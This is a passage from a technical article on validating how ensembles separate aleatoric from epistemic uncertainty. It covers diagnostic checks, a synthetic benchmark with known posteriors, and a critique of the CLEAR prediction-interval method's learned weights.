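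Even for a perfect ensemble, the second average should be larger than the disagreement term. If the truth and the members' means are all independent draws from the same posterior, the expected squared error of the ensemble's average prediction is $(M+1)/(M-1)$ times the expected disagreement term, or 1.5 times for five members. If the disagreement term of a five-member ensemble averages 0.02, the average product should therefore be 0.03. With noise of variance 0.04 and 250 pairs at unrelated inputs, the standard error of that average is about 0.005, which is small enough to detect a disagreement term half as large as it should be.

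This test checks averages and doesn't provide the confidence intervals that Johnson and colleagues prove for two-valued outcomes. It also covers only states the operator can return the system to.

### Weaker checks

Researchers often use checks that don't require repeated outcomes. The table applies them to the earlier ensemble whose noise term includes the effect of a shared bias of 0.3.

| Check | Result | Does it reveal the wrong split? |
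|---|---|---|
| Compare the noise term with a simulator's known noise | 0.13 against 0.04 | yes, if the bias also occurs in the simulator |
| Add noise of variance 0.04 | noise term rises to 0.17 | no |
| Train on more data | disagreement stays near zero | no |
| Leave a region out of training | disagreement rises there | no |
| Compare squared residuals with predicted variance | 0.13 against 0.13 | no |
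| Average the signed residuals by region | −0.3 | yes, unless the bias changes sign within a region |

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) uses a noisy sine curve with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 in some stretches and 0.25 in others, separated by gaps without data. The noise estimate can be compared with these known values, but the curve provides no correct value for epistemic uncertainty in the gaps.

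Wizgall and colleagues supply one by drawing the true function from a known probability distribution, so that they can also compute the correct posterior. Their target for epistemic uncertainty is

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[f]}_{\text{posterior variance}}+\underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[f]-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{error of the model's prediction}} ,$$

where the variance and the average are over the posterior. For the cart after two landings, the first part is 0.02. If the ensemble's average prediction is 0.3 from the posterior mean, the total is 0.11.

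One study tested 17 methods, including ensembles, on 312 tasks built from the inputs of 13 real datasets. Rank correlations with the correct values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Every method's epistemic estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than it followed the full epistemic target, so the methods tended to miss the model's own error. However, rank correlations don't reveal errors of scale, and the correct values depend on the distribution from which the tasks' functions were drawn.

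The study also gives reason to doubt another common check, which treats a high correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates as a sign of failure. The true noise and the posterior variance had an average correlation of 0.42, so accurate estimates would be correlated too. The ordinary ensemble's estimates had a correlation of 0.36, slightly below the true value. Methods whose correlation exceeded the true value by little were not necessarily the most accurate.

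One check is to add noise to the data and see how each estimate changes. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) does this with the temperature and load measurements of a network that predicts how insulation degrades. The aleatoric estimate rose with the noise and the epistemic estimate stayed fairly stable, which the paper presents as evidence of proper calibration. But an aleatoric estimate that starts 0.09 too high can rise by the right amount and still be 0.09 too high. Epistemic uncertainty should also sometimes rise with the noise. With ten landings per input, for example, doubling the cart's noise should double the disagreement term from 0.004 to 0.008.

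Young notes that researchers often validate an epistemic estimate by showing that it shrinks as the dataset grows, but that at least one widely used method has this decline built into its formula. Such a method would pass this check regardless of what it had learned. Ensemble members can also still share a bias when their disagreement falls to zero. An operator who doesn't know the possible worlds can't use Young's own test.

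Tracking the noise term as the dataset grows is more informative, because more data should not change the true noise. If the noise term falls, it probably included some epistemic uncertainty. But ensemble members that memorise noise underestimate it on small datasets, so their noise term rises with more data. The two effects can cancel, leaving the noise term unchanged.

One check is to train the ensemble without one part of the state space and see whether disagreement is higher there. This doesn't test whether disagreement rises by the right amount. In the earlier example of a robot that had never driven on tile, the correct variance was 0.25, but values of 0.01 and 1 would both have passed.

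The result also depends on which region is missing from the training data. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. Red wines are chemically far from white ones, and the ranking of methods on this test closely matched their ranking on the main benchmark. When the researchers compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, ensembles came first, but their AUROC was at most 0.67, and the two best methods on the main benchmark were close to chance.

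Comparing squared residuals with predicted variances in separate parts of the state space can reveal errors that cancel in the overall average. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* does something similar for language models that answer questions, by finding groups of inputs where a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident. But training a dynamics ensemble already fits the predicted variance to the squared residual, with β-NLL as well as with the ordinary loss, so agreement between them is weak evidence about the noise. Signed residuals are more useful, provided each region is small enough that the bias keeps its sign but large enough to contain plenty of held-out data.

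### What do better prediction intervals prove?

CLEAR, the method from Azizi and colleagues, gives each kind of uncertainty its own weight in a prediction interval:

$$\bar\mu\ \pm\ \bigl(\gamma_1\times\text{aleatoric width}+\gamma_2\times\text{epistemic width}\bigr).$$

For each of more than 4,000 values of the ratio $\lambda=\gamma_2/\gamma_1$, it chooses $\gamma_1$ so that the intervals contain the required share of held-out outcomes. It then keeps the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, a score that penalises both wide intervals and missed outcomes.

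CLEAR performed best on 15 of 17 datasets. The narrower intervals mentioned earlier are partly due to a better noise estimate, because CLEAR fits its aleatoric width to residuals instead of outcomes. A baseline that also fit residuals but used no epistemic width had intervals only 3% wider than CLEAR's, although its quantile loss was 9.4% higher. With an ensemble of neural networks as the epistemic estimate and a separate network for the aleatoric one, CLEAR's intervals were 28.6% and 13.4% narrower than those from each estimate alone.

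In simulations, intervals based only on noise missed too many outcomes where data were scarce. Intervals based only on epistemic uncertainty missed slightly too many outcomes where data were plentiful, and they were too wide elsewhere. CLEAR's intervals contained close to the required share of outcomes throughout. This is good evidence that the two estimates vary differently across inputs and that both are useful.

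Good coverage by the total interval isn't evidence that either estimate has the right size. Suppose the cart has ten recorded landings for every place and command, so that the correct epistemic width is 0.32 times the aleatoric width everywhere. On the calm stretch, the 95% widths are 0.39 (aleatoric) and 0.12 (epistemic), and their sum, computed before rounding, is 0.52. Multiplying the aleatoric width by 1.32 and ignoring the epistemic one gives the same interval, and so does multiplying the epistemic width by 4.16 and ignoring the aleatoric one. All three methods also give the same interval as each other on the windy stretch, so no score based on the intervals can distinguish them.

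The learned weights can therefore be misleading when used as measurements. In a study of house prices in Ames, Iowa, Azizi and colleagues reduced the training data and compared the weighted epistemic and aleatoric widths.

| Training data used | Weight on the aleatoric width, $\gamma_1$ | Ratio of epistemic to aleatoric width |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 14.1 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 250.5 |

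They describe this as correctly identifying the dominant source of uncertainty. The ratio did move in the right direction, but a 32-fold increase is implausibly large, because under the $1/n$ rule a fifth of the data should make the epistemic width only about 2.2 times as large. With 20% of the data, the chosen $\lambda$ was 100, the highest value on the grid in the main experiments, so the search may have reached its upper limit.
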